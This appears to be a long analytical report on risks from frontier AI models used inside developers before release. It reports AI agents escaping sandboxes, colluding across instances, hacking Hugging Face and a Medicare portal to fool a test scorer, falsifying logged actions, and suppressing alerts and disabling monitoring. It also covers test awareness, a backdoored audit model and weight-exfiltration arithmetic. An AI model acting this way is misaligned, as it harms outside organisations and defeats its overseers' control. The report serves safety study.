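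The evidence for the acceleration is stronger than the evidence for its cause, which is where the redactions matter most. The material METR saw but couldn't describe included key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, all of which a reader would need to check the 80% figure. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

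Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would imply for individual researchers. Cotra is at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. A model's capability depends on training compute and on the efficiency of the methods, so growth in capability, $g$, is roughly the sum of growth in compute, $c$, and growth in efficiency, $e$. If $g$ doubles while $c$ stays the same, efficiency has to grow faster by a factor of

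$$\frac{2(c+e)-c}{e}=2+\frac{c}{e}$$

The factor is 3 if compute and efficiency used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if efficiency contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or roughly 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the present figure to about 10 because the easiest discoveries are made first, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about 12. The result is very sensitive to the assumption of equal weights. If labour had twice the weight of experiments, a 2.5-fold speed-up would need only about 4 times the labour, instead of 6.25 times.

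These numbers matter because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. As Cotra describes the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its public August report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less sure in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), where it gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

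In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, 113 days after July 15. Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. The public may therefore have learned almost four months late that a threshold meant to give advance warning had been crossed.

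If AI progress becomes twice as fast, 42 days of internal use will cover as much progress as 84 days did before. AI can speed up testing too, but trials with human participants and judgements based on weeks of staff experience won't shorten in proportion.

### Results from models nobody outside can use

Outsiders who look only at released models can easily miss the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone fit a different explanation, that Mythos was a single jump and progress otherwise continued at its old rate. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build the next ones.) Including the unreleased models makes the single-jump explanation hard to defend, and raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

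Some of these models may never go on sale. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August report covers a model that is "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and that the company intends for internal use only. For a model like that, the decision to let staff use it matters far more than any date of general release.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reports that he used an unreleased research version of Claude. The model had helped settle one of the most famous problems in mathematics before it had any customers, and most people learned of its ability from the finished result.

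A proof is unusually safe to accept from such a model because a computer can check every step, so nobody has to trust the model. Most of what a model does inside an AI company can't be checked this way. If it recommends the wrong experiment, or writes ten thousand training examples that are slightly worse than they look, people may not find out until much later.

### Are employees the safest first users?

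A company has to learn how a new model behaves, and its own staff are in many ways the best first users. There are fewer of them than there are customers, the company can watch what they do, and it can switch the model off. The case of Mythos Preview supports this argument. By monitoring internal use, Anthropic found the behaviour that the 24-hour review had missed, and it was able to improve the model before giving it to more people.

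Internal use also avoids a problem with artificial tests, which is that a model may behave better than usual when it recognises one. In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. Anthropic therefore treats monitored internal use as a key part of its evidence.

The danger a model poses depends at least as much on its access as on its number of users. A customer can expose their own files, while an employee may give the model access to training code and research systems. As Mythos Preview proved reliable, Anthropic's staff often gave it more access than earlier models and checked on it less. Meanwhile, the company urged the outside partners in Project Glasswing, its limited release for software defenders, to keep the model away from settings where reckless actions could do damage that is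 hard to reverse.

The monitoring is incomplete. Anthropic's main monitoring system uses Claude Opus 4.6, a weaker model, to read records of what Mythos Preview did. It covers most but not all agentic use, and it flags problems after they happen. Researchers then read about 50 records a week. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to evade the system and found one kind of attack that it almost never caught. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview was unlikely to discover and exploit such weaknesses by itself, which is reasonable for that model but less reassuring about a more capable successor.

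Other companies have similar problems. Bot Mutiny also reports on a three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the finding that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human knowing.

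Staff may also use a model too narrowly to bring out its faults. To test its auditors, Anthropic once trained a model to insert bugs only after it had worked across several sessions with the same memory file. The auditors missed the behaviour, and although Anthropic's monitoring detected it, ordinary internal use at the time would not have triggered it. A fault like that could stay hidden until the company adopted a new tool or customers found a new use for the model.

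Internal use is a good way to learn about a model if access starts small and widens as evidence comes in. Mythos Preview went from a small testing group to widespread internal use after one day. A few weeks of restricted use, on systems where a mistake could do little harm, would have produced some of the same evidence at lower risk. It would also have slowed the company's research, and rare faults might still have appeared only with wider use.

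An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility starts in training and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. Mills also reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing their most advanced models and keep them for internal use. This would protect the public from misuse by customers, but the companies could still use the models to build stronger ones, and outsiders would have even less opportunity to find out what the models can do. Some of the employees Mills describes would go further and stop training new models.

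## Can a model affect the outside world before anyone releases it?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. The test measured how good OpenAI's models were at hacking, so that the company could decide what safeguards they needed. OpenAI ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should have had no route to the open internet.

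### From the first warnings to the break-in

OpenAI had warnings well before July. According to its August technical report, agents in training had been leaving one another notes on a shared internal service since May, and by May 26 some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this at the time. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. On-call staff traced the activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4 the agents' activity knocked out the shared service, and the next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

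Agents were back on the internet by July 8. They broke into Hugging Face on July 11 and remained active there until July 13. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one small part of the company's systems to having administrator-level access in several of its computer clusters. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, cut off the agents' access on July 13 and told the public on July 16. OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were responsible. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 OpenAI received an alert about agents interfering with its research systems. It linked its agents to the intrusion on July 20, when its investigators found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected. OpenAI informed Hugging Face and began containment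 that day, then made a public disclosure on July 21.

Stopping the models took longer. OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work with the main model's family by July 23, and on July 25 it halted all training and use of the main model. On July 29 it shut down a checkpoint it had missed. A developer can switch off any model on its own machines, but OpenAI needed nine days to find the last known copy.

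### What the agents were after

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

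In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had gone to Hugging Face for the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This explanation fits the test better. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved in OpenAI's evaluations, and some of those are probably impossible. Of the tasks the agents discussed, 93% were among these 198. An agent can't steal a solution to an impossible task, but it might still be able to fake a pass.

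The agents had already worked out how to produce answers the scorer would accept, but they wrongly expected it to also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face to find clues about this check, which OpenAI had never built.

In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they expected it to help the group. A narrow goal like this is less worrying than a plan to do damage, but Hugging Face had to deal with the break-in either way.

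OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13, and could redact non-public information. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT‑5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They noticed no lying by the agents but aren't confident that they would have. The head counts come fairly directly from logs, while the account of motives depends more on which passages the AI picked out.

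### Which of the models had OpenAI released?

About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release and that only a small number of its staff used. The other 5% or so ran on GPT‑5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had offered in a limited preview. OpenAI released Sol generally on July 9 (OpenAI, *GPT‑5.6*, 2026), two days before the break-in, while agents based on it were taking part in the tests.

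OpenAI ran the copies of Sol in the sandbox without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests from customers, because it wanted to measure the model's full ability. After the incident, it found that models' tendency to attack surrounding systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A model may therefore be most dangerous while its developer is testing it, before any customer has access.

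### The Medicare portal

In the other well-documented case, an internal OpenAI agent was doing a much more ordinary task, researching medical spending, when it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This happened in the early morning of June 19, Australian time, and the agent retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

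The agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) describes it as a research model. Customers therefore weren't using this version, though OpenAI could have been selling one with safeguards.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by August 12, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that officials were furious about the delay.

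| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in begins | July 11 | June 19 |
| OpenAI detects its agents' part in it | July 20 | By August 12 |
| OpenAI tells the organisation affected | July 20 | September 10 |
| Delay from act to detection | 9 days | At most 54 days |
| Delay from detection to notice | Less than a day | At least 29 days |

How soon a company detects a break-in depends on its monitoring, while how soon it tells anyone depends on its procedures and the law. OpenAI informed Hugging Face almost as soon as it made the connection, but by then Hugging Face already knew about the attack and lacked only the attacker's identity. The Australian government, by contrast, knew nothing, and for at least 29 days OpenAI was aware of a vulnerability in a government system that the system's owner had not heard about. Services Australia confirmed on September 15 that the vulnerability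 was real. A company searching billions of records needs time to be sure of what it has found, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning before the full account was ready.

### Testing is a use

Tests supply much of what a company knows about a new model, so the decision window for testing itself is usually negative. If testing starts on date $t_s$ and the results reach someone who can act on date $t_k$, then

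$$W_{\text{testing}} = t_s - t_k < 0$$

unless the people in charge already know enough from an earlier checkpoint or a similar model. A negative window is harmless if the test has no effects outside the sandbox, and most tests presumably have none. At Hugging Face the effects reached another company's live systems during the period meant for deciding about safeguards.

How long OpenAI had to prevent the break-in depends on who needed to know. Its on-call staff had evidence on June 27, 14 days before the attack, that agents were misusing the shared service, but this did not lead them to stop the test. Responders had evidence of a serious compromise on July 5, six days before the attack. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of the agents' communication at the time. The company understood that its agents were attacking outsiders on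 July 20, nine days after the attack, so measured from that date the window was −9 days.

This complicates the case for longer testing before release, because the model runs for longer, often with its safeguards off, and each extra week adds risk if the sandbox is leaky. It makes more sense to secure the sandbox before the first test, and to begin with a few agents and limited tools instead of tens of thousands of agents at once, than to rush the tests. Staff would probably go on using the model even if testing ended sooner.

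### A warning shot, or a foreseeable accident?

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) called the attack "a warning shot". OpenAI described the incident as unprecedented, said the lessons applied to the whole industry, and predicted that criminals would deliberately use groups of agents like these. It also called the case an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages between agents.

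The combination of events in July may have been rare, but OpenAI's findings make the incident look less like an outlier. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that one part of the incident, out-of-bounds probing of the model's surroundings, had become more frequent as training went on. Some of this probing had earned the model rewards, which would have encouraged more of it.

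OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of its research systems and extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluation. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitors flagging something worrying. If the teams on duty can't confirm within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also specifying who has authority to stop a test, and it plans alignment evaluations for models it uses only internally.

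According to OpenAI, the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have changed the window from −9 days to at least one day, which is ample under a 30-minute rule. This depends on the monitoring continuing to work. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some of the recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, although all of these cases were small trials. In October, OpenAI reported that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

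California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. It wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from them. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

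No court has ruled on these claims, but OpenAI's chronology offers a fair amount of support for the one about foreseeability. Agents had escaped to the internet in May and taken over an internal service in June. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. In its defence, it had blocked the routes it knew about before restarting the tests, and the agents found a new one. Another escape was easy to foresee, but it would have been much harder to predict that hundreds of agents would cooperate to attack an outside company.

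### How far the cases generalise

The Hugging Face attack was not a typical incident. Defense One (2026) quotes Cotra calling it "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier incidents. Smaller incidents seem fairly common. Anthropic has reported agents escaping sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

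Nobody outside the companies can work out how often this happens. In its July updates, OpenAI listed four accounts on other services that its agents had accessed during the Hugging Face incident, plus "a few" from other evaluations. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Eighty incidents would be a tiny share of billions of runs, but even a failure rate of one in 25 million would produce that many in two billion runs.

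Any count of these cases is a minimum, because others may have gone unnoticed. Hugging Face caught its intruder before OpenAI did, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach only after searching old records. Two cases from one company in one summer also can't establish a typical delay before detection. The problem is less specific to OpenAI, because other developers also have to run capable agents to find out what they can do. Mills's sources at Anthropic and OpenAI describe the most advanced internal models as difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

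## How could theft or a leak end the developer's control?

A company that keeps a new model on its own servers can switch it off, though finding every copy may take time. It loses that option once someone else has the weights. Outsiders can also use the model on the company's servers or learn how the company built it, and each kind of loss affects the developer's control differently.

| Loss | What the taker gets | Can the developer reverse it? |
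|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | A private copy, free of the developer's filters and monitoring | No |
| Weights leaked by an authorised holder | The same copy, usually for anyone who cares to download it | No |
| Unauthorised access to a hosted model | Use of the model on the developer's or a contractor's systems | Yes, once somebody notices |
| Stolen research methods | A quicker or cheaper way to build a similar model | No |

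Theft and leaks both put the model's weights in outside hands, but the developer will probably learn of a leak much sooner. People who leak weights tend to post them publicly, so the company finds out within days. A spy has every reason to keep quiet, so the company may still be deliberating about a launch long after a foreign government has started using the model. A thief also doesn't have to wait for training to finish, because a late checkpoint can already do most of what the final version will do.

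### Leaks by people with permission

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on February 24, 2023, and offered the weights only to approved researchers. About a week later the weights were circulating online, presumably because someone with authorized access had shared them. Meta could ask websites to remove the files, but it could not delete copies that people had already downloaded.

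According to RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, at least one leading model, and possibly a second, has leaked in a way its developer cannot reverse. RAND's examples are LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

Sharing weights with a limited group is risky because one careless or disloyal recipient can leak them. If 500 people hold a copy and each has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 92%. A limited release through the developer's servers avoids this risk because the partners never receive the weights.

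There are several reports of outsiders reaching hosted models or company systems in 2025 and 2026, but apparently no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### The reported access to Mythos Preview

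In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). The best-known case of unauthorised access came nine months later and involved a more dangerous model.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, for selected partners only. A small group in a private online forum gained access the same day, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by SiliconANGLE (2026). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had credentials, but the group still had to guess the model's web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026) adds that the guess drew on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.

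Members of the group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration of the model. They had used it regularly but reportedly not for hacking, partly to avoid detection. One person connected to the group said the group could also reach other unreleased models, according to The AI Track's *Anthropic Investigates Unauthorized Access to Claude Mythos Preview*. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication of activity beyond the contractor's environment or of any effect on its own systems.

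If the report is right, Anthropic's restriction on who could use the model held for less than a day. The group still had access two weeks later, when Bloomberg published its story on April 21.

The weights apparently never left systems that Anthropic or its contractor controlled, so Anthropic could still cut the group off. This case therefore falls short of an effective release, although the difference meant little until somebody noticed the group's access. Cutting off access doesn't erase what users have already learned. A group that wanted to attack people could have spent those two weeks collecting unpatched software flaws and kept the list after losing access.

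### Two tests of security in the autumn of 2026

On October 26, 2026, a security startup called Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Anthropic runs a programme that lets outside researchers look for weaknesses. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party software for sales, personnel and IT. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic says the agents did not reach customer conversations, source code or model weights.

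An Anthropic spokesperson said Cathedral had first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules and exaggerating the danger to national security. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the *Washington Post*. He thought the problem was significant and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

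The failed direct attack is some evidence that the weights are secure, but only modest evidence, because Cathedral was a young company looking for flaws to report and an intelligence agency could spend months on the same target.

The other case involved an employee. On September 30, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a conference room television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI concluded that one of its engineers had planted it a few days earlier. The company fired him and told the FBI, and agents arrested him on October 9. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

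The engineer has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations. His trial will start on January 20, 2027, and prosecutors have not charged him with espionage (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). He was out on bond by late November (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*). If OpenAI's account is correct, the company found the device fairly quickly, but only after someone with a staff badge had put it in a room that executives used.

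### Why research methods are harder to protect

A recorder behind a television can't copy a model's weights, but it could pick up a remark about which training method worked. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, points out that some valuable methods fit into a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A company can keep its weights, which are a large file, in a few guarded places, but its methods are spread across documents, chat messages, experiments and the memories of its staff.

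AI companies have already lost confidential information through both hacking and accident. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers designed their models, according to AI Frontiers. On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published a file from which anyone could reconstruct the 512,000 lines of source code behind Claude Code, its programming tool. The leak included no model weights, but people copied the code across the software site GitHub within hours, according to Digital Applied, and Anthropic couldn't take it back.

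Someone who steals a method still needs data, a great many chips and months of training before there is a model to use. The theft therefore leaves the original model under its developer's control, but brings forward the day when somebody else can match it. (Rivals can also learn from a hosted model's answers by distillation, the subject of a September 2026 warning from US security agencies that eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers.)

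Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing knowledge so that few people ever know a complete method. Against the most capable states, they think a company might need isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel and remote work. Those measures would heavily burden research, which depends on people sharing their findings, and some would take years to prepare.

### RAND's five security levels

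RAND's 2024 study of model weights, based partly on interviews with 32 experts, lists 38 ways to steal them, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. Some are cheap. A $180 USB cable, for example, can give an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attacker a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it can probably stop | Examples of protection |
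|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login; access controls on sensitive data |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers; logs of all sensitive interactions |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and company insiders | Staff reach weights only through interfaces that make copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data |
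| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Measures comparable to those for nuclear weapons, in AI Frontiers' description |

For SL4, a standard operation is one that a leading state can carry out more than 100 times a year. SL5 has to withstand rarer operations, and a state might spend years preparing one for a single target. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which appeared in 2026, is a first draft of detailed requirements for that level.

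Developers say little about their security levels. Google's model card for its 2025 model Gemini 2.5 describes its security as "aligned with RAND SL2", according to AI Frontiers. SL2 doesn't cover insider threats, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, notes that the companies don't publish their levels and that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own machines, which even SL2 prohibits.

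A company can also have some protections from a high level while missing others from a lower one. Anthropic limits outgoing data and lets only approved programs run on its systems, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats both as steps towards SL4. But SL3 requires suppliers' security to match the company's own, and both Cathedral and the Mythos group got in through suppliers. Neither is known to have reached any weights, so these cases don't prove that the weights themselves had less than SL3 protection.

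### Do internal models need stronger protection than public ones?

A thief would often prefer an unreleased model to a product, though most discussion of model security concerns products. AI Frontiers argues that a country trying to lead the field, and not just follow closely, would have to steal internal models soon after training, because models are already several months old when they launch publicly.

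*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that companies protect their internal models less well than the models' capabilities warrant. Besides helpful-only versions, companies keep models that researchers have deliberately trained to be as dangerous as possible, or to deceive, to study the results. Some derivatives may never get a full evaluation because a small team made them for one project and nobody plans to release them. The essay therefore recommends an inventory of every internal model and an automatic first check of each. Any model riskier than the company's best public one would get stronger protection by default, at least enough to defeat the attackers described in RAND's SL4.

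The essay also argues that attackers are getting faster. It says the average time from the discovery of a software flaw to a confirmed exploit fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. That average can hide large differences between flaws, but even a much smaller fall would leave defenders less time to fix them.

The essay acknowledges that strong security has drawbacks. Researchers need to run, modify and compare models, and every extra approval slows them down. Isolated networks are expensive, and people used to an open office may not want to work under those conditions. But an internal model should in one respect be easier to protect than a product. RAND notes that a public service has to be online around the clock, which limits how far a company can isolate it. A model with a few hundred users in one company doesn't have that constraint.

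A company has to decide on the level of security before training, using a forecast of what the model will be able to do. It can't build an isolated facility in the few weeks between a worrying test result and a planned launch, and the weights are worth stealing throughout those weeks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework partly reflects this. It requires extra safeguards during development for any model that has reached, or that OpenAI expects to reach, its "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* objects that the framework is vague about what those safeguards would be, and that a model could be riskier than anything on sale without reaching the Critical level.

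### How long copying takes

The size of the weights gives the developer some protection. For a model with $N$ weights, each stored in $b$ bytes, the time needed to send a copy over a connection of $r$ bits per second is

$$T=\frac{8Nb}{r}$$

because a byte has eight bits. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, a speed that many homes can buy, copying it takes 8,000 seconds.

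| Outgoing speed | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

A thief who starts at midnight with a gigabit connection has the whole model before the security team arrives in the morning. At 10 megabits per second, the same theft takes more than a week. If the company needs time $d$ to notice the transfer and time $s$ to stop it, it can interrupt the theft when

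$$d+s<T$$

A limit on outgoing data gives the developer more time by making $T$ longer. It also makes the theft easier to spot, because the thief has to keep an unusual connection open for days. An incomplete copy is much less useful than a whole one, since a model missing a large part of its weights generally won't work.

By the same calculation, a company that could count on detecting and stopping a transfer within 30 days would have to limit total outgoing traffic from the machines that store the weights to about 3 megabits per second. The limit has to cover all routes out combined, because a thief could copy the weights as quickly over ten connections at 10 megabits per second as over one at 100.

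A popular product may need to send out more data than such a low limit allows. A token of text takes up about four bytes, so a service that produces a million tokens per second sends out about 32 megabits of legitimate answers per second. A thief who could disguise the weights as answers and use all of that capacity could copy them out in less than three days. A company can partly avoid this problem by serving customers from many separate machines, each with a tight limit, or by checking that outgoing data is text.

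Thieves can also shorten the copying time. Storing each weight in half a byte cuts the file to 500 gigabytes and the transfer at 10 megabits per second to 4.6 days, though it usually makes the model less accurate. Someone with physical access could avoid the network by carrying a disk out.

The protection a limit gives also depends on who can change it. RAND's SL4 calls for hardware to enforce the limit, whereas *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that Anthropic enforces its limits in the network. An intruder with administrator control of the network might be able to raise a network limit, but would find it much harder to alter dedicated hardware without visiting the building.

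A nine-day delay helps only a company that watches its traffic closely. RAND notes that most advanced persistent threats, typically state hackers, go undiscovered for years. In July 2026, OpenAI took nine days to connect the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. Noticing a steady outward flow of data is a different and probably easier job, but if it also took nine days, a thief copying at 10 megabits per second would already have about 97% of the terabyte.

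### What a thief still needs

To run a stolen model, a thief needs its weights, enough computing power, software that fits the model's design, and people who can make the hardware and software work together. If the company has encrypted the weights file, the thief also needs the key, or has to take the weights from a machine that is already using them.

Many organisations could get enough computing power to run a stolen or leaked model. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 1 terabyte of weights needs at least 13 of them. Allowing for working memory, two standard servers with eight chips each would probably be enough to run one copy. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a frontier model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), while training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million. A criminal group could rent enough chips to run a few copies.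 Running thousands of copies, for research or for attacks on many targets at once, would take a data centre, which some states have but most criminals don't.

The software depends on the model's architecture, which is how its parts fit together. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because many employees know it and one of them could leave with it memorized. An expert might also work it out from the structure of the weights. If the design resembles published ones, free software for open-weight models will provide much of what is needed, but an unusual design could require weeks of engineering.

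A state laboratory that already runs large models could plausibly have a stolen one working within days. An amateur with the same file might never manage it without help, although one competent person could publish instructions for others. The thief would lack some of what customers get, such as the search tools and programming software around the model. The thief would also lack the developer's classifiers, which normally run as separate programs, but their absence is unlikely to be a hindrance.

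A stolen copy doesn't receive the developer's later improvements, and its commercial value may fade within months as better models appear. Its ability to do harm can last longer. Software companies can patch the flaws it can exploit, but many users install patches late or never, and there is no equivalent fix for people's vulnerability to a new pathogen.

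## How soon do rivals reach the same capability?

Even if a company keeps its model secret and protects the weights from theft, it can't stop others from building a model that does the same things. Rivals buy similar chips, hire from the same small pool of researchers and read much of the same published work. They may already be nearly finished. SecureBio began testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on April 2, 2026, five days before Anthropic announced that it would restrict Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. GPT-5.5 turned out to be nearly as good at hacking as Mythos Preview.

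### Measuring the lag in months

Comparing models from different years is awkward because benchmarks go out of date. Epoch AI gets around this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which fits one statistical model to the results of many benchmarks. Each AI model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $a_b$, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

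$$\text{score}_{m,b}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

so two models can get comparable ratings even if they have few tests in common. GPT-4 was at 126 points in March 2023, GPT-5 is at 150 and GPT-5.5 at 158. Since September 2024, the highest rating has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI's trend estimate.

To turn ratings into a lag, Epoch AI takes each day $d$ and finds the best open-weight model available, $O_d$. It then looks for the latest earlier date $s$ on which the best model of any kind, $F_s$, was not significantly better:

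$$L(d)=d-\max\{s\le d:\Pr(O_d>F_s)\ge 0.05\}$$

The probability comes from refitting the index on many random resamples of the benchmark data. The lag averaged four months from January 1 to May 28, 2026. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

The 5% test favors the open-weight model, which counts as having caught up unless the older model is clearly better. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on April 20, 2026, has a rating of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, has a rating of 153.5. Kimi K2.6 is rated lower, but the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the test might treat the two models as level. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher rating, the average lag grew to six months. The average gap of 8 points suggests a similar lag, since the frontier takes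 about seven months to gain that much.

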